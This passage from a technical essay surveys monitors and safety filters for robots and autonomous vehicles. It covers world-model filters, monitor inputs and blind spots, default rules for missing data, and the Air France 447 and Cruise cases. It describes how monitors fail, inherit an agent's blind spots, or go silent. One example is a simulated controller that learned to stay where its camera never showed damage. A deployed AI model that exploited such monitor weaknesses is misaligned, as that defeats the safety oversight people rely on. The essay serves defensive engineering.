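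In their estimation-gap experiment, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax was not to exceed 72 °C. The robot had a colour camera and an infrared camera. Colour images sometimes show that part of the wax has melted, but they don't show its temperature. Kim and colleagues trained world models on 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. They built a safety filter on each model, a monitor that checks every proposed action and switches to a learned fallback when it predicts danger. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to make the arm lift it before the wax exceeded the limit.

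The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

The colour-only filter did intervene, so the 85% doesn't measure how often it failed to intervene. On average it intervened well before the limit, when the wax had a brightness of 0.587 in the infrared image; Kim and colleagues counted 0.75 as overheated. The timing was erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.303, and the fallback then usually left the pan where it was. The world model's predictions suggest why. In tests on held-out recordings, the colour-only model predicted overheating when the true outcome was safe in 14.9% of all samples, against 0.4% with infrared. One example was a recording in which the robot lifted the pan. If the model predicts danger whether or not the robot lifts the pan, a fallback trained on its predictions is unlikely to learn to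 lift it. The lack of temperature information therefore made both the alarm and the response to it worse.

The system's actions and the evidence of danger are even more closely linked in a simulation by Kim and colleagues. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc, but colour images show burn damage only after it leaves. A filter given only colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, where the images never showed damage, even as its heat passed the limit. Given infrared images instead, the filter learned to accelerate the vehicle away before it overheated.

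In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A spill meant more than five visible grains outside the bottle. The colour camera clearly shows rice on the plate, but before a spill it can't show whether the bottle contains any. The robot also had a touch sensor on its finger. The task policy was trained to spill, and it planned its movements in action chunks. Kim and colleagues ran it 50 times on a filled bottle without intervening and recorded the world model's predicted chance of a spill. The colour-only model gave a probability below 20% for more than half of the chunks that then caused a spill. The model that also used touch did so for only one.

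### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". If a share p of the cases is unsafe, the uncertainty without any observation is the entropy

H(Y) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

The mutual information I(Y;X) is H(Y) minus the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Dividing it by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation gives no information about safety, to 1, when it determines whether the case is safe. If 10% of cases are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits, so a score of 0.221 leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty and a score of 0.801 leaves 0.09 bits.

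Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly for images, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the label from observations encoded by the world model. The classifier's average cross-entropy loss on new recordings estimates an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so the resulting score estimates a lower limit on the information available.

| Task and input | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
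|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

Accuracy is misleading for wax because only about 10% of the wax samples in the prediction test on held-out recordings were unsafe. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "safe" would have an accuracy of 0.90, higher than the colour camera's 0.870. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, shows the colour camera's weakness better, and mutual information separates the two cameras most clearly.

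A low score could mean that the camera didn't capture the information, the encoder dropped it, or the linear classifier was too simple to extract it. For wax, the physics suggests that the camera didn't capture it. In other cases, the builder could train a stronger classifier on the raw observations. If it does much better, the observations contain the information, and either the encoder dropped it or the linear classifier failed to extract it.

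The rice results show the limits of the test. Colour images alone score 0.962 because they show almost perfectly whether a spill has happened, and adding touch raises the score only to 0.968. A builder who chose sensors by this score would leave out the touch sensor, even though it was decisive when the robot had to anticipate a spill.

Kim and colleagues therefore test for prediction gaps separately. They give the world model three time steps of history, let it predict the next 16 from the planned actions alone, and compare the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones. Overall scores again hide the gap, because easy cases dominate the average. The F1 score, which combines false and missed classifications and has a maximum of 1, was 0.988 for the model using colour and 0.991 for the one using colour and touch. But where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75%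 of the time. To find a prediction gap, the builder should look at those disagreements or at the moments just before a known failure.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to install the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried to manage with the colour camera alone during operation.

For wax, they used the infrared camera only in training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its mutual information score was only 0.15, no better than before, because training can't add a temperature reading to a colour image. The filter had apparently learned that lifting a pan prevents overheating, but not how to recognise when the wax was close to the limit. It tended to lift the pan too early, at an average brightness of 0.522 compared with 0.695 for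 the filter that used both cameras, and its timing varied about three times as much.

For rice, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and calibrated the alarm threshold on the 50 recorded spills, aiming to miss about 12% of the chunks that cause a spill. The colour-only controller then had to switch to its fallback whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, while the threshold for the controller with touch could be 24%. They ran each controller 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

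| Controller | Poured from filled bottle (unsafe) | Poured from empty bottle (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both controllers came close to the target on the filled bottle, but the colour-only controller did so by refusing most pours, including 82% of the harmless ones. Its miss rate of 14% and false alarm rate of 82% add up to 96%, close to the 100% expected of a monitor that can't tell safe from unsafe. For the controller with touch, the sum is 54%. These are estimates from 50 trials each, but the 95% intervals for the share of empty-bottle pours allowed don't overlap (9% to 32% with colour only, 45% to 73% with touch).

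The colour-only model could never detect what was in the bottle, so it predicted low risk just before a spill when uncalibrated and caused needless refusals once calibrated. The two calibrated controllers would look equal if only their miss rates were reported. The builder therefore has to test a monitor on safe states that resemble the hazards as well as on the hazards themselves.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters* shows how to count the refusals in advance for monitors that read a latent. An image encoder gives nearly every recorded moment its own latent, so safe and unsafe cases almost never match exactly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and actions into cells and consider a monitor that makes one decision per cell. To catch every recorded hazard, this monitor must refuse every cell that contains one, including any safe cases in that cell. They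 call the share of all safe cases that fall in these cells the overlap, and it is the smallest share the monitor can refuse without missing a recorded hazard.

Suppose 1,000 safe cases fall into three cells. The first cell has 500 safe cases and no hazards, the second has 300 safe cases and 2 hazards, and the third has 200 safe cases and 40 hazards. The overlap is 50%, and more than half of it comes from the second cell, which has only two hazards. If the builder accepts missing those two, the monitor refuses only 20% of the safe cases. Smaller cells might also separate the two hazards from the safe cases near them, and a trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell. The overlap is more useful for comparing representations at the same cell size than for predicting how often a finished monitor will refuse.

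## Choosing what the monitor reads

A monitor can read the agent's internal representation, compute a separate representation from the same sensors, or use its own sensors. These options differ in the resources they require, how early they allow a warning, and how often the monitor fails at the same time as the agent. The last difference matters most because the monitor's job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

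### Costs and warning times

The agent's representation is usually the input that takes the least extra computation, because the agent computes it anyway. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The monitor measures how far the activations just before the network's last layer lie from those that the training data produce, and checks whether successive action plans agree. Together the two checks increased the time per decision by 1.3% on one model and 2.2% on another. The builder needs access to the network's internals and its training data, and a preparatory pass over the data for one task took about an hour.

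Activations exist before the robot moves, so they can give an early warning. Seligmann and colleagues found that checking activations typically raised the alarm sooner than comparing plans, but was less accurate.

A separate encoder on the same sensors requires a second network, time to run it and, in most designs, recordings labelled safe or unsafe. It can warn of a hazard as soon as it appears in the observation, even if the agent's encoder discards it. But any sensor failure affects both encoders. If the delivery robot has knocked its camera upwards, both receive pictures of the ceiling.

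A monitor with its own sensors can warn of a danger before the agent's sensors register it. A range sensor on the robot's side would pick up the approaching trolley while it was still outside the front camera's view. Adding sensors means adding hardware and software to interpret the readings, and somebody has to verify that software. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't have three properties at once: being simple enough to verify, rarely intervening without need, and catching every danger early enough to avert a collision. Detecting danger reliably with few needless interventions takes sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

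Separate sensors can still fail for the same reason. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes of failure among the ways a monitor's safety argument can break down. Both components may depend on an outside system such as GPS, or different sensors may find the same situations difficult. At a glass door, a laser scanner would be a poor complement to the delivery robot's camera, because much of the laser light also passes through the glass. An ultrasonic sensor would receive an echo from the glass.

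### How a monitor inherits blind spots

Suppose the agent's encoder produces the same latent for a closed glass door and an open doorway. The policy then chooses the same action for both, and the robot drives into the glass. A monitor that reads this latent is missing the same information as the policy, so it can stop the robot at the glass only by also stopping it at every open doorway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent and the monitor each overlook 10% of glass doors. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same door in 1% of cases. If the monitor reads the agent's latent and their misses always coincide, both overlook it in 10% of cases, and the monitor prevents none of the collisions. A test on all glass doors would still show that the monitor detects 90% of them. With a second encoder that reads the same images, the rate of shared misses would probably be between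 1% and 10%, since a pane with hardly any reflection is difficult for both encoders.

A monitor that reads the agent's latent inherits only the blind spots caused by information the encoder drops. The latent may represent a hazard well even when the policy responds badly, perhaps because the expert never demonstrated what to do in that situation. The monitor then has a fair chance of catching the mistake.

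Encoders drop information about hazards because they are trained for other objectives. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes information that is sufficient for the task from information that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can predict the same reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues add that an encoder need not keep safety information when it is trained to reconstruct images, or to give the same output for altered versions of one image. For instance, an encoder trained to ignore changes in brightness might discard the robot's shadow on a wall, which could be the only sign of how close the wall is.

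The survey also warns that components trained on shared data can fail together. A separate encoder trained on the agent's old recordings may have the same gaps as the agent's own network, because neither was trained on examples of the states that follow a mistake.

### A maze with a movable block

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues tested how much the representation matters when the sensors stay the same. They used the maze described earlier, where a planner steers a ball past a block, and placed the block at random in one of seven free cells in each episode. Every encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive 64-by-64-pixel camera images, which are the only inputs that show the block.

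Each action consists of five pushes on the ball. The filter checks one action at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs that use the safety labels in different places:

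- **Planner's latent.** The world model trains without safety labels, and a small classifier learns to predict hazards from its latent.
- **Jointly trained latent.** The world model also learns to predict the safety label, so that planner and filter can share one latent that should contain what both need.
- **Separate safety latent.** The original world model stays unchanged, and a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone. It compresses each observation to 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two.

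They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards and then ran the same planner with each of them.

| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
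| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The overlap is the smallest share of safe cases that a filter making one decision per cell can refuse without missing a recorded hazard. Such a filter would refuse almost every safe action if it read the planner's latent. The percentages depend on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the planner's latent and 37% for the safety latent, but the gap remained.

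The working filters use trained classifiers instead of cells, and all three came close to the 2% target. That target covers all hazards, and walls caused most of them. The filter on the planner's latent could therefore accept 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block and still accept just 1.8% overall. These figures imply that block hazards made up at most about an eighth of all hazards. A builder who looked only at the overall miss rate would have considered the three filters equally safe.

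Mootz and colleagues exposed the weakness directly with 600 pairs of scenes. In each pair, the ball's position, its velocity and the proposed action were identical. Only the block's position differed, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. Using the planner's latent, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it never distinguished the hazardous scene from the safe one. It missed 19% of the hazards and raised a false alarm in 81% of the safe scenes, which is no better than chance.

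The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder was trained to predict the next latent and to infer which pushes had moved the ball. A stationary block may contribute little to either task unless the ball hits it. Adding the safety labels to that training helped surprisingly little, though this was a single training run with one weighting of the two objectives, and another weighting might do better.

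The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals with the separate encoder's filter, the same share as with no filter. With the filter on the planner's latent, the ball got stuck short of the goal in 61% of the episodes with reachable goals. All three filters prevented most collisions, compared with the unfiltered runs, where 37% of all episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block.

The filter using the separate encoder allowed wall contacts in 6% of episodes, against 1% with the planner's latent, a difference of seven or eight episodes out of 150. Part of the difference may be that a ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything. But a filter that read the block's position and everything else directly from the simulator allowed wall contacts in only 3% of episodes and reached 74% of the goals, so the separate encoder could still improve. The builder could also set a stricter threshold.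 At a miss target of 0.5%, the separate encoder's filter refused 24.7% of safe actions, which is still fewer than the planner's latent filter refused at a miss target of 2%.

These results come from one simulated environment and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, whereas in use the filter evaluates actions chosen by a planner. Refusal rates also partly reflect how easily a classifier can learn from its input. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the full true state, which contains everything relevant, but 16.1% when given the safety latent.

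### Reading a robot policy's activations

Many monitors for vision-language-action models use the agent's internals, because a large network trained on many tasks may already represent the information a monitor needs. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters. Mahato and Ren ran the model unchanged on five simulated manipulation tasks and recorded one vector of activations at each step. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%.

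They then fitted a probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations and scores how likely a failure is to be near. On steps from failed runs, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen step from the last 15 before a failure scores higher than another randomly chosen step, and 0.5 is chance. A check that slightly altered the image and measured how much the actions varied had an AUROC of 0.496.

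The result is weaker than it looks. Mahato and Ren used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed for fitting and testing, so the probe may have learned to recognise particular runs. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A third alteration, a change of colours, caused no failures, so it couldn't test the probe.

The best probe produced 3.32 warnings per episode on unaltered images when the alarm threshold was set so that 5% of steps on those images exceeded it. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43% of the unaltered episodes in the main test, but an operator would still have to deal with about three per episode.

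Mahato and Ren stress that a probe's accuracy shows only that information is accessible in the activations, not that the policy uses it to act or that it causes the failure. They also didn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the images, so the activations may add nothing useful to what the camera provides. A monitor can work without revealing a mechanism, but then its builder can't tell which cue it depends on. For example, if the probe responds to poor image quality, it will miss failures that happen in good light.

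To test whether a policy uses some internal information, a researcher has to change that information and watch the robot. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They named a feature after a concept, such as "gripper closing next", if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active. Then they held a feature at a high value while the robot worked. For 12 of 14 motion features in OpenVLA, this drove the arm in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

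In another model, π0.5, the same intervention moved the arm the wrong way. Keeping the feature labeled as forward movement along one axis highly active reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The feature reliably indicated the movement and affected the arm, but the correlation alone was not enough to predict the direction of the effect.

The named features worked well as monitor inputs in simulation. On π0.5, a monitor that read them detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that read the full activations. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the full-activation monitor. On a physical robot, however, Ahmed and colleagues couldn't distinguish either monitor's performance from chance. The operator had stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so few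 of the recorded frames showed a failure.

One variant of the monitor did better, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in a task with a pot and a stove. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup but missed every failure on the first, because attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. Even a monitor inside the policy therefore needs recordings of the kinds of failures it is meant to catch.

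### Watching where the policy attends

Attention, the weighting a network gives each part of its input, offers a more readable signal. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each part of the camera image influences the next action. It adds up this influence separately for the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all remaining objects and the gripper. The monitor compares how these four shares change over time with a successful run, stretching or compressing time so that a slow run can still match. After two seconds to settle, it stops the robot if the mismatch stays above a threshold for three seconds.

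They tested it on four policies, with ten simulated kitchen tasks and 13 rewordings of each instruction. The monitor detected from 87% of failures (58 of 67, for OpenVLA) to 100% (11 of 11, for π0.5), and it stopped 3–5% of successful runs. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second run, depending on the policy. For π0.5 it came at 5 seconds, the earliest the rule permits, so the attention had often gone wrong from the start.

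In most of the failures that the monitor missed, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. Attention on the bowl shows which object the policy is aiming for, but not that the gripper is a centimetre too far to the left. The tests may also overstate how well this signal works, because Darwish and colleagues varied only the wording and kept the objects in fixed positions. A misunderstood instruction is just the kind of error that sends attention to the wrong object.

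Under the same stopping rule, a record of the robot's actions detected 72–100% of failures across the four policies, a probe trained on labelled failures detected 73–100%, and the policy's own uncertainty detected 15–91%. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only actions, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals. But the same network produces those actions, so they can look normal even when the network is mistaken. For example, a robot that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway drives towards it smoothly.

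Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their combination of activations and action plans, which can miss failures where both look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores part of its instruction. An attention monitor might catch the ignored instruction, so combining signals from one network can help, but none of those signals can show a hazard that the network never registered.

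### Checks before settling on an input

The most informative check uses pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard. For the delivery robot, a pair could show the same corridor with the glass door open and closed, or the same crossing with and without the trolley. The robot's position, speed and proposed action must match, or the monitor could use those differences to tell the scenes apart. The builder counts the pairs in which the monitor permits the action in the safe scene and stops it in the unsafe one. If the monitor makes the same decision for both scenes in nearly every pair, it isn't responding to the hazard, even if its overall accuracy is high.

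Pairs that share the same hazard but differ in everything else test for the opposite fault. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant objects to scenes or reworded the instructions, reran the policy, and used the new runs to train and calibrate a probe on the policy's activations. This improved the probe's detection of failures under changed conditions. Changing the scene can also change the policy's actions, so each new run needs its own label for success or failure.

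It is useful to compare a monitor with a simple rule. On a physical robot with one policy, Rajaprakash and colleagues raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that declared every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a timer that raised an alarm once an attempt outlasted 95% of the successful ones. The timer's alarms came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while the monitor's came after 10 to 28. If a monitor reads internal activations, the builder should also train a classifier on the raw observations to see whether the activations improve detection.

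The builder should test the monitor on runs that start from positions and random seeds not used in its training. The block in the maze showed why the builder should also report misses separately for each kind of hazard. Detection rates should be split by what the agent was doing, too, because a monitor may flag 90% of the glass doors where the agent brakes by itself but almost none of those the agent is about to hit, which are the only ones that need a monitor.

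## Deciding what the monitor reports when it cannot see

Even a well-chosen input sometimes fails to arrive, arrives late or shows nothing useful. The monitor still has to output something, and the agent will act on it. The builder must therefore decide in advance what the monitor reports when it has no evidence of either danger or safety.

### Two rules and a third output

Under a permissive rule, the monitor reports safety unless it finds a sign of danger. Under a strict rule, it reports safety only when it finds evidence that conditions are safe. For the delivery robot, a sign of danger could be an obstacle less than a metre ahead, and evidence of safety could be two metres of visible floor in front of the wheels. When the robot faces the blank wall, the grey image contains neither an obstacle nor any floor, so the permissive rule lets the robot drive on and the strict rule stops it.

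The two rules agree as long as the monitor has a good view, and differ when its input is missing, stale or invalid.

| What the monitor receives | Permissive rule | Strict rule | Three outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image, two metres of clear floor | Go | Go | Safe |
| Current image, person half a metre ahead | Stop | Stop | Unsafe |
| Missing: no image | Go | Stop | Unknown |
| Stale: clear floor, but three seconds ago | Go | Stop | Unknown |
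| Invalid: tilted camera, only ceiling | Go | Stop | Unknown |
| Misleading: clear floor behind a closed glass door | Go | Go | Safe |

The glass door defeats all three designs, because strictness can't help where safe and unsafe states produce the same input.

The strict rule produces the same output for a person and for a dead camera. The robot can wait for the person to walk on, but waiting won't repair the camera. A third output, "unknown", lets the system restart the camera or call an operator instead. Recording unknowns separately also keeps the monitor's record accurate, because a monitor with a failing camera would look cautious if the builder counted them as alarms, or reliable if they were counted as silence.

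A builder can end up with the permissive rule by accident. Software often stores a score it can't compute as "not a number", and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. The instruction "raise an alarm if the score is above 0.8" then raises no alarm, while "continue only if the score is at most 0.8" stops the agent. The two instructions are equivalent whenever the score is a number, so tests with working sensors won't reveal the difference. Replacing a missing score with zero or the last known value can also prevent an alarm.

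Stale input is harder to recognise than missing input because the image itself may be perfect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale state estimates among the faults that can invalidate the assumptions behind a proposed action. The monitor needs to know when the camera took the image and how long the evidence in it lasts. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.5 metres to stop, and last saw 2 metres of clear floor. If nothing else moves, that image justifies driving on for

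(2 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 1 second.

At half the speed, it lasts at least two seconds.

Most monitors run several checks, so the builder needs a rule for combining their results. The combined output should be "unsafe" if any check finds a hazard, "safe" if every required check finds positive evidence of safety, and "unknown" otherwise. Averaging only the available scores would hide the fact that a check had failed to produce one.

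### What strictness costs

The strict rule causes needless stops. If the robot's camera takes ten images a second and loses one in a thousand, it loses 36 an hour, and a robot that stopped for each would be of little use. The last good image justifies driving on for a second, so only about ten losses in a row would stop the robot. Independent losses almost never produce such a run, but a dead camera still stops the robot within about a second.

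People also respond less to alarms that repeatedly turn out to be needless. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), the French air accident authority's report on the loss of Air France flight 447, cites studies of why operators ignore audible warnings. The reasons include warnings that are unreliable, aggressive or rare, and a heavy workload makes the problem worse. Because operators may also ignore rare warnings, reducing the number of alarms isn't a complete solution. Giving "unknown" its own signal at least means that a dirty lens doesn't set off the alarm for a person in the way, so people have less reason to ignore that alarm.

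Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, give the left lane of a motorway and a tunnel as examples of dangerous places to stop. They want a vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, which may require it to keep driving for a while with reduced abilities. Stationary vehicles can also endanger people elsewhere. Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about Cruise's stranded robotaxis in San Francisco, and accusations that the company's cars interfered with emergency vehicles.

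Responding in stages limits these drawbacks. When direct sunlight blinds the cameras, the vehicle described by Törngren and colleagues drives more cautiously for a short time. The delivery robot could slow down as soon as images stop arriving, stop when its evidence expires, and call an operator if the monitor's output remains "unknown". A second sensor that covers the same hazard could supply the missing evidence and let the robot continue. The builder should apply the strictest rule where "unknown" outputs are rare and a wrong guess would do great harm.

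Any movement in this sequence needs its own evidence. For example, before a robot backs away from a grey surface, it must confirm that nobody is standing behind it.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The agent was the human crew, and the monitor was the stall warning. The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the air. When it is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The warning sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold.

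According to the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left display soon fell from about 275 to 60 knots. The flight computers switched to a mode that keeps the stall warning but no longer prevents a stall. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

The left display recovered after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, when the angle of attack was about 6 degrees. The pilot kept making nose-up inputs. Within a minute the angle exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

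The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. The system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, so it had no valid reading that could exceed the warning threshold. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* reproduces an earlier BEA note that gives a second limit of 30 knots for the speed values themselves.

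About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down, as recovery required. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the warning returned, ending the silence that the nose-up inputs had led to. The alarm was correct, because every valid reading of the angle was still above 35 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle, and the BEA explains that the 60-knot limit serves especially to prevent spurious warnings. But an airliner at 35,000 feet with measured speeds below 60 knots either has faulty speed sensors or is in serious trouble. The angle reading may be useless in both cases, but the monitor should not go silent in either. It treated the absence of a valid angle as the absence of a stall, when it should have reported that it could not determine whether the aircraft was stalled.

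A test could have exposed this by simulating a fully developed stall, keeping the nose up until the speed readings became invalid, and then lowering the nose, but the system would have passed a test that ended when the warning first sounded.

Other defaults in the same warning system can make the warning sound earlier or later. The threshold falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to that of sound, rises. If the available Mach readings disagree, the system uses the highest valid one, which makes the warning sound earlier. If none is valid, it uses the threshold for speeds below Mach 0.3, which makes the warning sound later. A builder therefore has to check the default for each input separately.

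The flight computers handle doubtful speeds more strictly. They reject a speed that differs too much from the other two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject them as well and switch to a mode with fewer protections. This comes close to reporting "unknown", although it leaves the crew with an aircraft that is harder to fly.

Validity limits also miss readings that are wrong but plausible. The BEA calculates an example in which blocked probes make an airspeed of 272 knots appear as 97, well above the 60-knot limit. The same error turns a headwind of 30 knots into an apparent tailwind of 249. A check that compared the calculated wind with its value a minute earlier would detect the jump.

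The magazine Flying notes that the final report recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. A European certification rule, as quoted in a pilots' forum discussion of the recommendation (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012), requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to about where the warning began. This applies the strict rule to the end of an alarm, which may stop only on positive evidence that the danger has passed.

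The silence didn't cause the stall, and a continuous warning might not have saved the aircraft, since the crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning and that the aircraft doesn't display the angle of attack directly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew either thought the stall warnings were spurious or took the shaking of the airframe for a sign of excessive speed. An automatic fallback wouldn't make those mistakes, because it could act on the alarm without interpreting it.

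The link between the agent's actions and the monitor's input also exists in machines. A controller that took a silent alarm to mean success would have raised the nose again as soon as lowering it brought the alarm back. A controller can learn this kind of behavior, as Kim and colleagues found when their simulated vehicle stayed on the hot disc, where its camera never showed damage.

### The aircraft on the controller's screen

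Missing data also looked normal on the ground. An air traffic controller in Dakar had created a flight plan for the aircraft, and the traffic system generated a "virtual" flight that followed the planned route. The controller's screen still showed the flight at 3:41, almost an hour and a half after the crash, even though Dakar had never established radio contact or a data connection with the aircraft.

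The screen did distinguish the two kinds of information. Flight 447 appeared as a square, which meant that a controller had accepted its flight plan, while another Air France flight that was sending its position appeared as a triangle. But the square was not an alarm, and the controllers went on exchanging estimates of when the missing aircraft would leave the area.

The traffic system also alerted the controller if an expected position report was three minutes late, but only for connected aircraft. The crew's three attempts to connect had failed, twice because the system contained no flight plan and once because the plan lacked the aircraft's complete registration. The BEA later simulated the flight with a working connection and found that the system would have reported the change of altitude and the loss of the connection. That couldn't have prevented the crash, but it could have raised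 the alarm on the ground sooner. A similar check on a robot should also cover a sensor that never starts sending.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped briefly, then drove on with her underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated, and Cruise (2024) filed its report with the state regulator. A technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent shows what the car's software registered at each step.

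| Time from the car's impact | What happened | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian | Both correctly tracked, neither expected to enter the car's path |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the car's lane | Only intermittent classification and tracking |
| −0.25 s | Braking and steering commands begin | Occupied space ahead, without an accurate track |
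| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | A collision at the side of the car |
| 1.78 s | The car stops for less than 0.1 s | Not yet at an acceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 s | It drives on and drags her, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | Her legs, briefly, but neither classified nor tracked |
| 5.8 s | The car is still moving | One wheel's rotation out of step with the others, which triggers an immediate stop |
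| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) | |

Exponent concluded that the first collision may have been unavoidable. To prevent it, the car would have had to start braking by the time the pedestrian landed in its lane. The software compared the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan with the car's planned path, but didn't check whether the pedestrian and the Nissan might collide with each other. An earlier reaction might have made the impact less severe.

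The car dragged the pedestrian for a different reason. Its software located an impact using the object tracks from just before it. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could then detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track didn't match her position, and the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane.

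That fallback looked safe because the software had the wrong location for the pedestrian. If she had been beside the car, towards the next lane, pulling over would have taken the car out of traffic and away from her. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the place where it had stopped.

Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not affect the choice of fallback. The collision software treats every object other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, even an object it can't classify. This strict default worked, but the software relied on an inaccurate track for the pedestrian's position instead of reporting it as unknown.

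The Nissan created the original danger, but the self-driving car's own motion then put the pedestrian underneath it, where its software no longer tracked her. The software inferred a side impact and allowed the car to move again. A check before restarting could have required positive evidence of where she was. After a real side impact, she should have been beside or behind the car, but the software wasn't tracking her anywhere, so the check should have reported "unknown" and kept the car stationary.

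Other evidence was available. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The anti-lock brakes registered an event 0.23 seconds after the impact, when a front wheel ran over her, and the traction control registered another at 3.8 seconds, as her body resisted the car's movement. The check that finally stopped the car compared wheel speeds and needed no information about a pedestrian, but by then the car had been moving again for about four seconds.

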